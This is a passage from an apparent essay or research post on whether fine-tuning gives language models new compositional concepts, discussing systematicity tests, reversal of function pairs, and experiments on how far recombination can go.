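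Systematicity is stricter than generalisation to new cases, because a model could do well on many new cases and still be unable to reuse the same parts in other combinations. The small transformers that could use a fact as the first hop of a chain but not as the second hop clearly don't meet this requirement. GPT-4o also fails it if it can act as a chatbot from a description but can't name the chatbot from its behaviour.

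After RL on string functions, Llama did better, reaching 64% on pairs of functions it had never practised combining. That average doesn't show whether a model that can handle one combination can also handle related ones. Researchers could test this by taking the pairs it gets right in one order and reversing them. If success in one order were unrelated to success in the other, and all pairs were equally hard, it would get about 64% of the reversed pairs right. A systematic model should do much better, even after allowing for some functions being harder than others. For a "harmful request" concept, researchers could teach a model to recognise requests for one kind of harm in a new language or format, then check whether it immediately recognises requests for other kinds of harm there.

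A model that failed such a test could still have a composite concept, since people also make mistakes with unfamiliar combinations, and a unit can be useful in a limited range of positions. But the failure would be evidence against the stronger claim that the model has learned a general rule for combining parts.

### What remains in dispute

Many of these arguments answer different questions. The claim about pretraining text is that the base model already had the concept. The sampling argument shows only that the base model could produce the right output, though it is often taken to show that the model had the concept. Fodor assumes that new units are built from old ones and denies that this adds expressive power. The case for calling recombination generalisation rests on performance in new cases, while systematicity concerns whether the parts can be combined in other ways. Somebody could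 accept that a model's parts all came from pretraining, that the base model sometimes produced the right answer by chance, and that fine-tuning still formed a unit that works on new cases. Whether to call that unit "new" is then mostly a question of terminology.

A factual disagreement remains about how far recombination can go. If fine-tuning only selects among what the base model can do, repeated rounds should take the model little further than the problems that the base model solves occasionally. If each new unit can become part of the next, later rounds should reach problems that the base model would practically never solve. Yang's results favour the first prediction for mathematics and physics, and the Manufactoria results favour the second for one family of programs. The experiments used different tasks and different rewards, and only the Manufactoria model got credit for partial success.

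Researchers could compare the two predictions by training one model on increasingly difficult problem families in turn, without solutions from a stronger model. At each stage, they would give the original model a large, fixed number of attempts at the same problems. They would also suppress any unit the trained model had formed at the previous stage. If the trained model could then no longer solve the new problems but could still solve equally difficult unrelated ones, the earlier combination would have become a building block for the later one.
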